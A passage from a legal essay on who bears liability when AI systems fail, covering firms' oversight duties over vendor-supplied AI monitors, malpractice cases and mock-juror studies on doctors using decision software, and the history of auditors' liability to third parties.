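Suppose the vendor in the running example carelessly releases an update that makes its monitor worse at spotting fake invoices. The user firm's checks are reasonable but miss the fault, and six extra accidents cost outsiders $300,000. Under the ordinary contractor rule, the victims can claim only from the vendor, and only if it owes them a duty. If the user firm's duty of oversight were non-delegable, they could claim the $300,000 from the firm, which could then try to recover it from the vendor.

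The rule on non-delegable duties would not help the ten victims whose accidents the monitor misses even when it works as advertised. The rule still requires somebody to have been careless, and nobody was careless in those cases.

The argument for such a rule has four premises:

1. An AI agent can seriously harm outsiders if its safeguards fail.
2. The user firm chose to run the agent and has more control over the safeguards than the outsiders do.
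3. Outsiders cannot choose or inspect the monitor.
4. Without the rule, some victims of a vendor's carelessness would get nothing.

The first premise is true of some agents but not others. *Maloney* drew on a principle about activities that threaten death or serious injury unless the equipment is carefully maintained. An agent that controls a vehicle or a drug pump fits that description, but one that processes refunds usually doesn't. Courts are also already cautious about imposing liability for purely financial losses.

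The second premise is right that the firm has more control than a stranger, since the firm can test the monitor on its own tasks, limit what the agent may do, and change vendors. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) likewise argues that liability rules should account for how much control people have, and contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a patient who doesn't know that a hospital is using AI on them. But the landlord in *Haseldine* also had more control than his visitor, and he won. The firm doesn't control the vendor's engineering, which was at fault in this example.

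A firm may also struggle to see its vendor's evidence. In May 2026, a magistrate judge in Mobley's case ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and legal privilege protected it (Maatman and colleagues, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The ruling concerned opponents in a lawsuit, not customers. A customer with enough bargaining power could demand test results in its contract, but a small firm might have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

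The third premise is hard to dispute, but it is true of most accidents involving contractors. For example, people whose flat is flooded by a plumber working upstairs did not choose the plumber. The premise supports a special rule for AI only in combination with the fourth, which depends on the vendor. Haseldine could sue the lift engineers. If the victims of a bad monitor could sue its maker just as easily, and the maker were insured, they would have much less need to sue the user firm. If the maker owes them no duty or has no money, the case for the rule is strong. The case fails when a small start-up runs the agent and a large technology company supplies the monitor, because the start-up may be unable to pay.

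Schneier offers a different reason for holding firms liable for what their AI does. If a company were liable for its human writers' mistakes but not for its AI's, it would have a reason to replace the writers with AI. This is a good argument against letting a firm blame its own chatbot, but a weaker one against the contractor rule, which already lets firms avoid liability by hiring outside people.

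The three cases also suggest that courts could treat oversight as several duties. Building a program that recognises fake invoices takes expertise, and a user firm might fairly trust a specialist to do it, as the landlord trusted his engineers. Keeping the monitor switched on and responding to a warning that the agent is about to delete the customer database are more like clearing the step. A firm that pays an outside company to read those warnings should still be liable when nobody reads them.

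## Medicine: professional judgment between the software and the patient

Doctors were taking advice from software before anyone sold monitors for AI agents, and some of their patients have sued over the results. In these cases, a trained professional sees the software's output, can disagree with it, and decides what happens to the patient. Courts have had to work out how much the software company can owe a patient when the doctor made the final decision.

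### Two rules that point towards the doctor

In most industries, common practice is only evidence of reasonable care, as in *The T.J. Hooper*. Medicine has traditionally followed a different rule, the *professional standard of care*, which requires doctors to use the skill and care that others in their field ordinarily use in the same circumstances. The profession's usual practice therefore largely determines what the law requires. English law has had a similar test since *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), although judges can reject a medical practice that has no logical basis.

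*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in the standard of care in both the United States and Germany, away from custom and towards what a competent physician would do with the knowledge and resources available. A doctor who follows an unusual recommendation from an AI system breaks with custom, but under the newer standard may still be able to show that a competent colleague would have done the same.

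A company normally has to warn its product's users about the dangers. Under the *learned intermediary rule*, the maker of a prescription drug can instead meet this duty by giving an adequate warning to the prescribing doctor. Almost every American state applies the rule, according to *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?* (Weiss, 2018). The patient can't get the drug without the doctor, who knows the patient's history and can judge whether the warning applies.

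Suppose a label warns against combining a drug with a certain diet pill, and a doctor prescribes both. The manufacturer met its duty by warning the doctor. Competent doctors would not have prescribed both, so the patient's best claim is against the doctor. A software company would like to be in the manufacturer's position, and can argue that its program only advises. Weiss expects courts to hold that the doctor has a non-delegable duty to exercise medical judgment, whatever the program recommends. He leaves open whether the company would then escape liability.

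*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, concludes that traditional doctrine places liability squarely on clinicians. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers the UK and Ireland, describes courts as reluctant to hold developers liable. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when an AI system causes harm, while another 41% wanted to share it with the manufacturer.

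The learned intermediary rule covers only warnings, so a company that warned the doctor properly can still be liable for a badly designed product. And a doctor can protect the patient only from dangers the doctor knows about. If the software hides the problem from the doctor as well, the reason for the rule no longer applies.

### What patients have sued over

Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries that somebody blamed on AI or other software. Some of the 51 had nothing to do with medicine, and most involved ordinary software. The medical cases fell into three groups:

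- **Software that manages care or resources.** Patients sue the developer over a defect, or the hospital for poor maintenance. In one case, a hospital had allegedly failed to update the software on a surgical microscope.
- **Software that doctors consult.** A program screens patients or suggests a treatment, and the patient sues the developer for bad advice, the doctor for following it, or both.
- **Software inside a device.** Examples include implants, surgical robots and infusion pumps. One patient received a lethal dose of morphine after somebody made a mistake while reprogramming a pump.

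Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs often fail because they cannot identify a specific design flaw in the software. Showing that it produced an error isn't enough, and courts' doubts about whether software is a "product" make these claims harder to win. Suing the doctor is also difficult, because an AI model may work well for most patients and badly for a particular group, which makes it hard to prove that the doctor should have known not to trust it for the injured patient.

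The decisions may also not be typical of malpractice cases. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out that most settle out of court and out of the public record.

### Sampson v. HeartWise

In August 2015, 29-year-old Josh Sampson visited Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, owned by two family doctors. His father had died the previous December of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether anyone had inherited it. The clinic offered a screening programme licensed from HeartWise, a Texas company.

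The programme had up to 31 tests, including a limited ultrasound of one chamber of the heart. Clinic staff did the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into its software. The software compared the measurements with stored protocols and produced a report that marked each result normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report. According to one of the clinic's doctors, HeartWise never received the ultrasound images, and nobody interpreted them before Sampson died.

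The report marked his ultrasound measurements as normal. In September a nurse practitioner reviewed it with him and, according to his mother, gave him a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died seventeen days later. A private autopsy found that a congenital heart condition had caused a fatal disturbance of his heart rhythm.

His widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, the clinic and both doctors. The trial judge granted all of them *summary judgment*, which ends a claim without a trial when the evidence could not support a verdict for the other side. Alicia appealed to the Alabama Supreme Court, which decided *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* in May 2023.

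She argued that HeartWise owed her husband a duty of care because a mistake in its report could foreseeably injure him. The court accepted that it could, but the licence gave the clinic the final say over patient care. HeartWise had to provide the software, enter the data correctly and send back the report. The only mistakes it could be responsible for were therefore wrong data entry and inaccurate protocols, and the widow had not alleged either or produced evidence of them. She had complained of misread scans and a missed diagnosis, but reading scans and making diagnoses were the doctors' work.

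Her own experts made the claim harder to win. A cardiologist testified that the programme suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have used it on a 29-year-old. He said he was criticising the clinic, not HeartWise. In the terms used earlier for reasonable reliance, the clinic had used the tool outside its scope.

The court also held that HeartWise could not be at fault for errors of diagnosis and treatment, because a special Alabama statute governs claims about medical care. Both sides agreed that the statute did not cover HeartWise because the company was not a healthcare provider.

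The licence counted against Josh Sampson's widow, although he never signed it, because the court used it as evidence of which jobs HeartWise had taken on. A contract cannot bind an outsider, but the licence did not take away a right Sampson already had. A patient who could prove that the company typed in the wrong number, or that its protocols were inaccurate, would have a much better claim.

The court allowed the fraud claim against HeartWise to proceed. HeartWise had claimed in its brochure that the assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", and had also advertised the programme on its website. It argued that Sampson went to the clinic because his sister, a nurse, recommended it. But his mother remembered the family looking at the website together before making appointments, and the majority held that a jury could infer that he had relied in part on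 the website. The court did not decide whether the advertising was false or had caused his death, because HeartWise had not raised those points before the trial judge. The fraud claim against the clinic failed because Sampson was already there for his appointment when he saw the sign and brochures in the waiting room.

Justice Cook dissented on the fraud claim. On the clinic's form, Sampson had written "Sister" when asked how he heard about the clinic and left the "internet" box blank, and nobody could say what he had read on the website. The evidence of reliance was thin, but the ruling means that a company whose licence protects it from a negligence claim may still face a fraud claim over its marketing.

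The negligence claim against the clinic and the doctors also went ahead. The Alabama court revived it because the clinic and doctors had never asked for summary judgment on it, so the trial judge had no basis for granting it. Two justices would have let the judge's mistake stand because the widow had not first raised it with him. The court did not address whether a doctor may trust a report marked "normal". Summaries often miss the procedural reason for the revival. Mello and Guha, for example, write that the claim proceeded on the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinised the software's output or reached the right answer themselves.

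### When the software may have misled the doctor

Michael Taylor, who was 25 and had sleep apnoea, had his gall bladder removed at a Virginia hospital in April 2016. His surgeon, Alexandria Booth, wanted a device to monitor his blood oxygen continuously overnight and sound an alarm if it fell. She entered the order in Cerner software at 4:34 p.m., choosing "daily" from one menu and "once" from another.

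Booth did not know that choosing "once" set the start time to 10:00 the next morning, a default the hospital had chosen to suit its pharmacy. The order screen still showed 4:34 p.m., and the hospital could not change this feature of Cerner's software. The real start time appeared only on a second list, where this order was the last of 30 and reading the details meant scrolling across several screens. Booth approved all 30 at once. Nobody monitored Taylor's oxygen continuously that night, and at about 10:30 the next morning she found him unresponsive. A lack of oxygen had damaged his brain.

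His grandmother settled with the hospital and Booth's employer, and sued Cerner separately for $50 million. The trial judge gave Cerner summary judgment, but the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision two to one in *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022). It held that a jury could find that the misleading start time and the ability to approve a batch of orders without reviewing them were design defects. A jury could also find that Cerner should have warned its users. Booth's failure to read the second list did not end the claim, because an injury can have more than one cause.

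Cerner's software had a government-backed certificate for "safety-enhanced design". But the Fourth Circuit said that breaching government standards is only one of three ways to prove a design defect in Virginia, so certified software can still be defective if it falls short of industry standards or users' reasonable expectations. The court sent the case to trial without finding Cerner liable, and its opinion does not bind other courts because it is unpublished. Still, the decision fits the logic of the learned intermediary rule, because Booth was a poor safeguard against a wrong start time on her order screen.

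In *Skounakis v. Sotillo*, the software's advice was plainly visible. Michelle Skounakis had been on a weight-loss programme for almost six months when her progress stalled. Her doctor, Melissa Sotillo, was following software from the company Dr. G's and prescribed Cytomel, a thyroid drug that carries a prominent warning about its use for weight loss. Skounakis had also been prescribed the appetite suppressant phendimetrazine. She died of a blocked coronary artery within fifteen days.

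The patient's husband had a cardiologist ready to testify that the drug combination had killed her and that the program should not have included it. The trial judge excluded this evidence, partly because the cardiologist was not a software expert. In *Skounakis v. Sotillo* (2018), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey disagreed. It reasoned that he could say whether the drugs were right for the patient without understanding the code, and it sent the claims against both the doctor and the company back for trial.

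This lets plaintiffs avoid the problem that Mello and Guha identified, because they can challenge the program's advice instead of its code. The approach works best if the program gives the same bad advice every time, as when someone has built a dangerous drug combination into it. It is less useful against a statistical model that is right 95% of the time, because one wrong answer does not prove that its maker was careless.

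Weiss lists several questions that the New Jersey court did not need to answer, and its opinion is not binding precedent on any of them. One is how accurate such a program has to be, which a practising doctor may be unable to say. Another is how a patient proves that the software caused the harm when only the doctor could prescribe the drugs. A third is whether the learned intermediary rule would protect the company if it had told doctors to consult the drug labels, even though its own program had recommended the combination.

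### How mock jurors treat a doctor who overrides AI

Since few cases reach a verdict, researchers have tested how people might decide them. In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in which members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed either a bleed on a stroke patient's brain scan or an abnormality on a patient's chest scan. The samples had 652 and 682 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In some the radiologist had no AI, in some the AI also missed the problem, and in others the AI flagged it but the radiologist disagreed. Some participants were also told how often the AI was wrong.

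In March 2026, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues reported a second experiment in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*. All 282 participants read about a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged and the radiologist had dismissed. Half were told that the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and the rest that the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result.

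| Experiment | What happened to the brain scan | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No AI, radiologist missed the bleed | 56.3% |
| 2025 | AI missed it too | 50.0% |
| 2025 | AI missed it too, and jurors learned its error rate | About 33% |
| 2025 | AI flagged it, radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |
| 2026 | AI flagged it, radiologist read the scan once | 74.7% |
| 2026 | AI flagged it, radiologist read the scan before and after | 52.9% |

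Contradicting a correct AI clearly hurt the radiologist, but it is less clear that agreeing with a mistaken one helped. The 2025 experiment had roughly 130 people in each group, so a gap of six percentage points could easily be chance.

Telling participants the AI's error rates had a large effect. The figure of about a third comes from disclosing its false omission rate, the share of its "normal" results that are wrong. Participants who knew how often the AI made mistakes were also easier on a radiologist who had disagreed with it. Bernstein's explanation, according to Brown University, is that people tend to think AI is "magic and gets everything perfect" until somebody gives them the figures.

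A hypothetical example shows why jurors need this information. Suppose an AI system checks 1,000 scans, 50 of which contain a bleed. It flags 45 of the 50, but also flags 95 of the 950 healthy scans. About two-thirds of the 140 flags are therefore false alarms. A radiologist who accepted every flag would be wrong about most of them, but a jury only hears about a dismissed flag that turned out to be right.

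Jurors also judge a missed finding in hindsight. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, even a layperson can see it, which makes it hard to persuade a jury that an expert could reasonably have missed it. A flag from an AI system probably makes this harder, because it proves that the software detected the bleed at the time.

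The radiologist overrode the AI in both groups of the 2026 experiment, so it did not test rubber-stamping. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports the suggestion that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI, but this is an odd explanation when the radiologist overrode it. It seems more likely that participants gave credit for the extra effort, or for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result. The experiment can't separate these two, because the radiologist who formed an opinion first also looked at the scan twice. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that it is also unknown whether a second reading helps when the AI misses the problem.

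These percentages are poor forecasts of real verdicts. The participants decided alone after reading a short description, whereas real jurors hear rival experts under cross-examination and then deliberate together. The differences between groups are more informative than the percentages themselves, because participants were assigned at random and only one feature of the story changed. But the AI's role might matter less in a real trial, where jurors have much more evidence to consider. The radiologist's lawyers would also have to get the error rate admitted as evidence, and the patient's expert could argue that the rate was different for this kind of scan.

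### Do experts judge differently from jurors?

In the United States, a lay jury usually decides whether a doctor was careless after hearing experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on independent medical experts appointed by the court. Tacconelli and colleagues therefore compared laypeople with doctors, using a scenario from an earlier American experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021).

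Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The final sample had 1,202 American adults, 248 German physicians and 1,358 German adults.

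The table arranges the average ratings by the dose the patient actually received, with a higher number meaning a more reasonable decision.

| Dose given | AI's advice | American adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Agreed | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Disagreed | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Agreed | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | Disagreed | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

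(The article prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint, and its other statistics imply the corrected figure.)

The AI's agreement raised American adults' ratings by about 0.4 points whichever dose the doctor chose. It raised German physicians' ratings by about 0.8 points when the doctor departed from standard care, but for the standard dose the difference was small enough to be chance. German adults showed the opposite pattern, and the AI's support barely raised their ratings when the dose was unusual.

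So the penalty for contradicting AI seems to extend beyond lay juries, at least for a doctor who has also departed from normal practice. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage doctors from using AI, contrary to a common prediction. That prediction assumed that doctors would be punished for following AI advice that departed from standard care. In each of the three samples, accepting such advice was rated about the same as rejecting it in favor of standard care.

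The evidence on experts is limited. The physicians came from four university hospitals, and few may have had the specialist knowledge or courtroom experience of a court-appointed expert. They also answered a short survey, while such an expert would study the patient's records and write a report. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so people found even the lowest-rated decision fairly reasonable.

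### Does fear of liability weaken independent judgment?

A radiologist who has read these experiments might decide never to overrule an AI system. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, worries about this. He told Penn State that wrongly disagreeing with the AI "will be used against you". The radiologist's caution then leads to unnecessary scans, tests and anxiety for patients.

Fear of lawsuits plausibly pushes radiologists to follow the AI, but mostly when it raises an alarm. A radiologist who follows a false alarm orders another test and is unlikely to be sued over it, while one who dismisses a true alarm may face an angry jury. The same fear gives radiologists much less reason to accept the AI's all-clears, because half of the mock jurors still blamed the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed.

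Doctors may also trust an all-clear too readily even if they don't fear a lawsuit, through the over-trust that Htin calls automation bias. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this bias on 105 physicians, who treated 60 fictional patients with an invented drug. An AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

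The physicians saw the outcome after each decision, so they could have discovered that the drug was equally effective with or without the favourable label. But they gave it to 89% of the patients with that label and only 56% of the others. At the end they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50.

The physicians' own choices helped to hide the mistake. At those treatment rates, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, compared with about 14 of the others. The label seemed accurate because the physician had acted on it. Vinas and colleagues report that physicians in a second experiment also failed to notice that the drug had no effect.

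The physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label, while doctors in practice have much more information. No comparison group received the same labels from a human colleague, so the result may reflect trust in labels generally rather than trust in AI. Because no participant could be sued, the experiment could not test whether liability makes the bias worse. None of the experiments described here measured how doctors behave when they fear a lawsuit.

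Deferring more to AI can sometimes help patients. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says there is emerging evidence that radiologists are more accurate overall with AI. But when the AI is wrong, it can lead radiologists into errors they would not have made alone. To get the benefit without those errors, a hospital needs its radiologists to form their own view of at least some scans.

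One way to do this is to read each scan before seeing the AI's result, much as Htin's judge has to give reasons before seeing a risk score. This takes longer, and Bernstein says each practice will have to weigh the time against the lower legal risk. But the risk may not always fall. If a radiologist first spots and records a bleed, then changes the report after the AI marks the scan as normal, the patient's lawyer would have written proof that the radiologist had been right.

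## Auditing: who may sue over a careless report

A doctor who trusts faulty software may harm their own patient, but a financial auditor's report can mislead lenders and investors the auditor has never met. Courts have disagreed for almost a century about which of them may sue, and the same question arises for AI certificates. Auditors are the standard example of a *gatekeeper*, a private party that can block wrongdoing by refusing its approval. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) notes that established audit firms now offer "AI audits" too.

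### What an audit promises

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside accounting firm examines them and gives an opinion. Feinman (2003), in *Liability of Accountants for Negligent Auditing*, describes four kinds of opinion. An unqualified or "clean" opinion means the accounts fairly present the company's finances under accepted accounting rules. A qualified opinion lists exceptions, and an adverse opinion means the accounts do not present the finances fairly. In a disclaimer, the auditor says it could not do enough work to form an opinion. Large public companies nearly always get a clean opinion, partly because the auditor and client try to fix problems before the report comes out.

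A clean opinion offers "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error big enough to matter to a reader. Auditors rarely check every transaction. They pick entries in the books and look for the documents behind them, or pick documents and trace them into the books. They look for persuasive rather than conclusive evidence (Shore 2000, *Watching the Watchdog*). An audit that treated every document as a possible forgery would cost too much.

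Many people believe that a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud, a misunderstanding accountants call the *expectation gap*. Shore accepts that audits can miss fraud, especially when managers work together to hide it. But he thinks accountants overstate this limitation, because a well-planned audit should uncover material errors, including some frauds. An undetected fraud doesn't prove that the auditor was careless, but an auditor who skipped ordinary checks can't use the expectation gap as an excuse.

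Auditors describe the risk that remains with a formula:

Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that the accounts would contain a material error if the company had no checks of its own. Control risk is the chance that the company's checks miss the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Suppose a cautious auditor sets inherent risk at 100% and thinks the company's checks miss half of all errors. If the auditor misses 10% of the errors that get past those checks, the audit risk, or the chance that a material error remains after the audit, is 5%.

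The multiplication works only if the 10% is the auditor's miss rate for errors that have already got past the company's checks. Those errors are probably harder to find than average. If the auditor misses 30% of them, the audit risk is 15%. The same problem arises when a second check on an AI monitor overlaps with the monitor.

### A rubber importer's lender

In early 1924, the accounting firm Touche, Niven audited Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, and certified accounts showing a net worth of more than $1 million. Stern's company was insolvent. One of its employees had written $706,843 of fictitious sales into the ledger, just below a total a junior auditor had worked out. The junior auditor included the new figure, and apparently nobody checked it against the other books.

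The auditors gave Stern 32 numbered copies of the certified balance sheet. They knew he would show the copies to lenders, but not which lenders. Ultramares, a finance company, insisted on seeing a certified balance sheet, received one of the copies and began lending. Stern's company went bankrupt the following January, and a jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 against the auditors for negligence.

In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), the New York Court of Appeals rejected the negligence claim. Cardozo agreed that a jury could find the audit careless, but he feared that liability for honest mistakes would expose accountants to claims "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He had let MacPherson sue Buick fifteen years earlier, and he reasoned that the cases differed because a car is a physical force and an audit report is only words.

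Cardozo contrasted the case with *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), in which a seller of beans had asked public weighers to weigh a shipment and give the buyer a certificate. The certificate overstated the weight, and the buyer overpaid. The buyer could sue the weighers because informing the buyer was the purpose of their work. Touche worked mainly for Stern, and other people's use of its report was incidental.

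Ultramares could still pursue a claim for fraud. The auditors had certified as a fact that the balance sheet matched the company's books, and a jury might find that they had never checked. Cardozo treated pretending to know something as fraud, even if the speaker believes it is true. An opinion can also be fraudulent if the auditor doesn't believe it. His narrow rule therefore protected auditors who made honest mistakes, but not those who certified the accounts without checking them.

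### Four later answers

New York later turned Cardozo's reasoning into a three-part test for *near privity*, a relationship close to a direct contractual one (privity). Under *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen & Co.* (1985), the auditor must have known that the report had a particular purpose and that a known party would rely on it for that purpose. The auditor must also have done something that linked it to that party and showed that it understood the reliance. The court dismissed one lender's claim but let another's proceed because the second lender said the auditor knew it was the client's main lender and had often spoken to it directly.

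Section 552 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, is broader. It covers a limited group of people whom the auditor intends to inform, or knows the client intends to inform. They can sue only if they lost money in a transaction the auditor knew about, or one very like it. The auditor doesn't have to know the lender's name. According to Feinman, most states follow some version of this rule, but their courts interpret it in very different ways.

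New Jersey went further in *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983). Harry and Barry Rosenblum had sold their business for shares in Giant Stores, a retailer that had falsified its accounts, and the shares became worthless. The New Jersey Supreme Court saw no good reason to protect auditors more than manufacturers. It held that an auditor owes a duty to everyone it should reasonably expect to receive the accounts from the company for a proper business purpose, as long as they rely on them for that purpose.

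California had a similar rule until *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1992). Arthur Young gave a clean opinion on Osborne Computer's 1982 accounts, which showed a profit of $69,000. The investors' expert calculated a loss of more than $3 million. One of Arthur Young's senior auditors had found $1.3 million in unrecorded liabilities and wanted to warn Osborne's board about the company's weak controls, but his superiors did not send the warning. Osborne went bankrupt in September 1983, and a jury awarded its investors about $4.3 million for Arthur Young's negligence.

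The California Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that only the client can sue an auditor for general negligence. Other people can sue for *negligent misrepresentation* (making a false statement without reasonable grounds for believing it) only if they belong to the limited group in section 552 and relied on the report.

England had narrowed its rule two years earlier. Caparo was already buying shares in another company, Fidelity, when Fidelity published its audited accounts. Caparo then bought the rest, and said it had relied on accounts that overstated the profits. In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty over its purchases, as a shareholder or as an outside investor. The law required the audit to help shareholders collectively hold the managers to account, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. Auditors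 would owe a duty only if they knew who would receive the accounts and for what specific purpose.

An auditor can take on a duty by talking to the buyer. In *ADT Ltd v BDO Binder Hamlyn* (1995), an audit partner had met a company about to make a takeover and confirmed that he stood by the accounts. The High Court held his firm liable. Huntley and Mirchandani (1996), in *Liability of auditors*, took the ruling as proof that *Caparo* does not always protect auditors.

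### One lender under each rule

The table applies these rules to the Ultramares loans, varying what the auditors knew when they agreed to do the audit. For each variation, it shows whether Ultramares could sue over an honest but careless mistake.

| What the auditors knew | New York | Section 552 | New Jersey, 1983 | England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern would show the report to lenders in general (the real facts) | No | No | Yes | No |
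| Stern wanted it for a loan of about this size, but had not named the lender | No | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| Stern wanted it for a loan from Ultramares, and the auditors discussed the report with Ultramares | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Only the real facts, and Ultramares got its copy from another lender | No | No | No | No |

California's answers match the section 552 column, as long as Ultramares sues for misrepresentation.

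In the second row, the lender loses under New York's rule because the auditors never contacted it. The California Supreme Court fairly objected that New York's courts had given no reason for requiring contact. An auditor who knows that the audit is for a $165,000 loan already knows how much is at stake and can raise its fee or refuse the job.

New Jersey's rule is hard to defend in the last row. A lender that gets the report from another lender is just as foreseeable as one that gets it from Stern, yet only the second can sue. The New Jersey court seems to have shared Cardozo's worry about unlimited claims and settled on a practical limit.

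Section 552 avoids both problems, but it gives auditors a reason not to ask what a report is for. An auditor who learns about a planned loan may owe the lender a duty, while one who does a general annual audit usually owes lenders no duty.

New Jersey's legislature replaced the *Rosenblum* rule in 1995, as NJCPA's *The Privity Law* explains. The state's Supreme Court has since read the new statute as an attempt to restore privity. According to the Gibbons Law Alert, an auditor who first learns about a lender halfway through the audit therefore owes that lender no duty, because the duty depends on what the auditor knew at the time of the engagement.

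Lenders with close ties to the client sometimes succeed. In *Walpert, Smullian & Blumenthal v. Katz* (2000), a retired owner and his wife had lent money to his former company, a family business. The Maryland Court of Appeals agreed that there was enough evidence to find that the company's accountants owed the couple a duty.

### Do the arguments for a narrow duty apply to injured strangers?

Cardozo's main argument was that an auditor's liability could otherwise be unlimited. Justice Kennard, dissenting in *Bily*, thought this was exaggerated. Accounts go out of date within a few years, and lenders can't lose more than the company can borrow. She suggested that a legislature could cap the auditor's liability at a percentage of the client's reported net worth. For Stern's company, a 20% cap would have been about $214,000, which is more than the jury awarded Ultramares.

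The argument is weaker still for physical injuries. A falling lift can hurt only the people in or under it, while any number of people can read a report and lose money. An AI system that repeats one fault in thousands of places could injure many people, but so could a car with a faulty wheel, and courts do not excuse carmakers for that reason. The *Bily* majority itself quoted an earlier ruling that foreseeability may set "tolerable limits for most types of physical harm".

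The California Supreme Court also argued that investors and lenders can protect themselves by investigating the company, commissioning their own audit, demanding security for a loan or spreading their money across many companies. This argument is convincing for a large bank but less so for small lenders. If twenty lenders each paid $50,000 for a separate audit, they would spend $1 million to learn what they could all have learned from one careful audit.

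Unlike an investor, a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot has no deal with the operator to renegotiate and can't spread the risk of injury across a portfolio. The California judges likewise distinguished investors from the "presumptively powerless consumer" in product cases.

Their remaining argument was that managers are mainly to blame for false accounts, because managers prepare the accounts, choose what to show the auditor and decide who receives the report. This argument still has some force when the victim is a stranger, since a firm that runs a dangerous AI agent is usually more at fault than a certifier who failed to notice the danger. But Kennard replied that an innocent victim should still be paid, and that the auditor should be able to recover money from the client because the client is more at fault. Her reply is convincing when the victim is a pedestrian, who had even less influence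 over the managers than a lender.

The pedestrian still can't sue for negligent misrepresentation because they never relied on the report. They would need to bring an ordinary negligence claim, as some people injured by certified products have done.

The ten victims in the running example are in a worse position. Like the pedestrian, they can't protect themselves from the AI agent. But if they lose only money, their loss is the kind for which courts have restricted auditors' liability, and they haven't read the certificate either. None of the rules in the table would help them against a certifier. They would have to persuade a court that the reasons for restricting financial claims don't apply to people who never chose to take the risk.

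Nobody has settled whether broader liability makes auditors more careful. The *Bily* majority doubted that it does and predicted that auditors would avoid young companies in risky industries. Kennard answered that auditors in New Jersey and California had worked under broader rules for years and that nobody had produced evidence of the predicted harm. Feinman later surveyed the research and found that it did not resolve the disagreement.

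### When the client committed the fraud

A client that sues its auditor faces none of these difficulties over duty, because it hired the auditor. But if the client's managers falsified the accounts, the auditor can reply that a wrongdoer should not profit from its own wrong. American lawyers call this defence *in pari delicto*, meaning "in equal fault". It succeeds only if the law treats the managers' fraud as the company's own.

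The person suing is often a liquidator or trustee collecting money for the failed company's creditors. New York's highest court took a strict view of such suits in *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010), holding that a company is normally responsible for its managers' fraud unless they had abandoned its interests entirely and were acting only for themselves. A fraud that kept the company alive for a while would usually not fall within that exception, because the company benefited from it.

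New Jersey's Supreme Court had taken the opposite view four years earlier in *NCP Litigation Trust v. KPMG*. It held that an auditor could not use the managers' fraud to block a claim that it had negligently failed to discover that fraud.

The House of Lords accepted the defence in *Stone & Rolls v Moore Stephens* (2009), where one man had used a company he controlled to defraud banks. Canada's Supreme Court rejected it in *Deloitte & Touche v. Livent* (2017), after the founders of a theatre company had manipulated its accounts. Deloitte had to pay about C$40 million for its negligent 1997 audit. The Canadian court saw little point in a statutory audit if the auditor could escape liability whenever managers committed the wrongdoing the audit was supposed to detect.

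The results in *Stone & Rolls* and *Livent* are compatible, even though the courts reasoned differently. Livent had outside shareholders and directors who could have acted on an honest report. Stone & Rolls was a one-man company, so the only person who could have acted on a warning was the fraudster. By the same logic, an AI company whose engineers hid failed tests from its board would have a better claim against a careless certifier than a company whose whole board knew about them.

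### Auditors who rely on software

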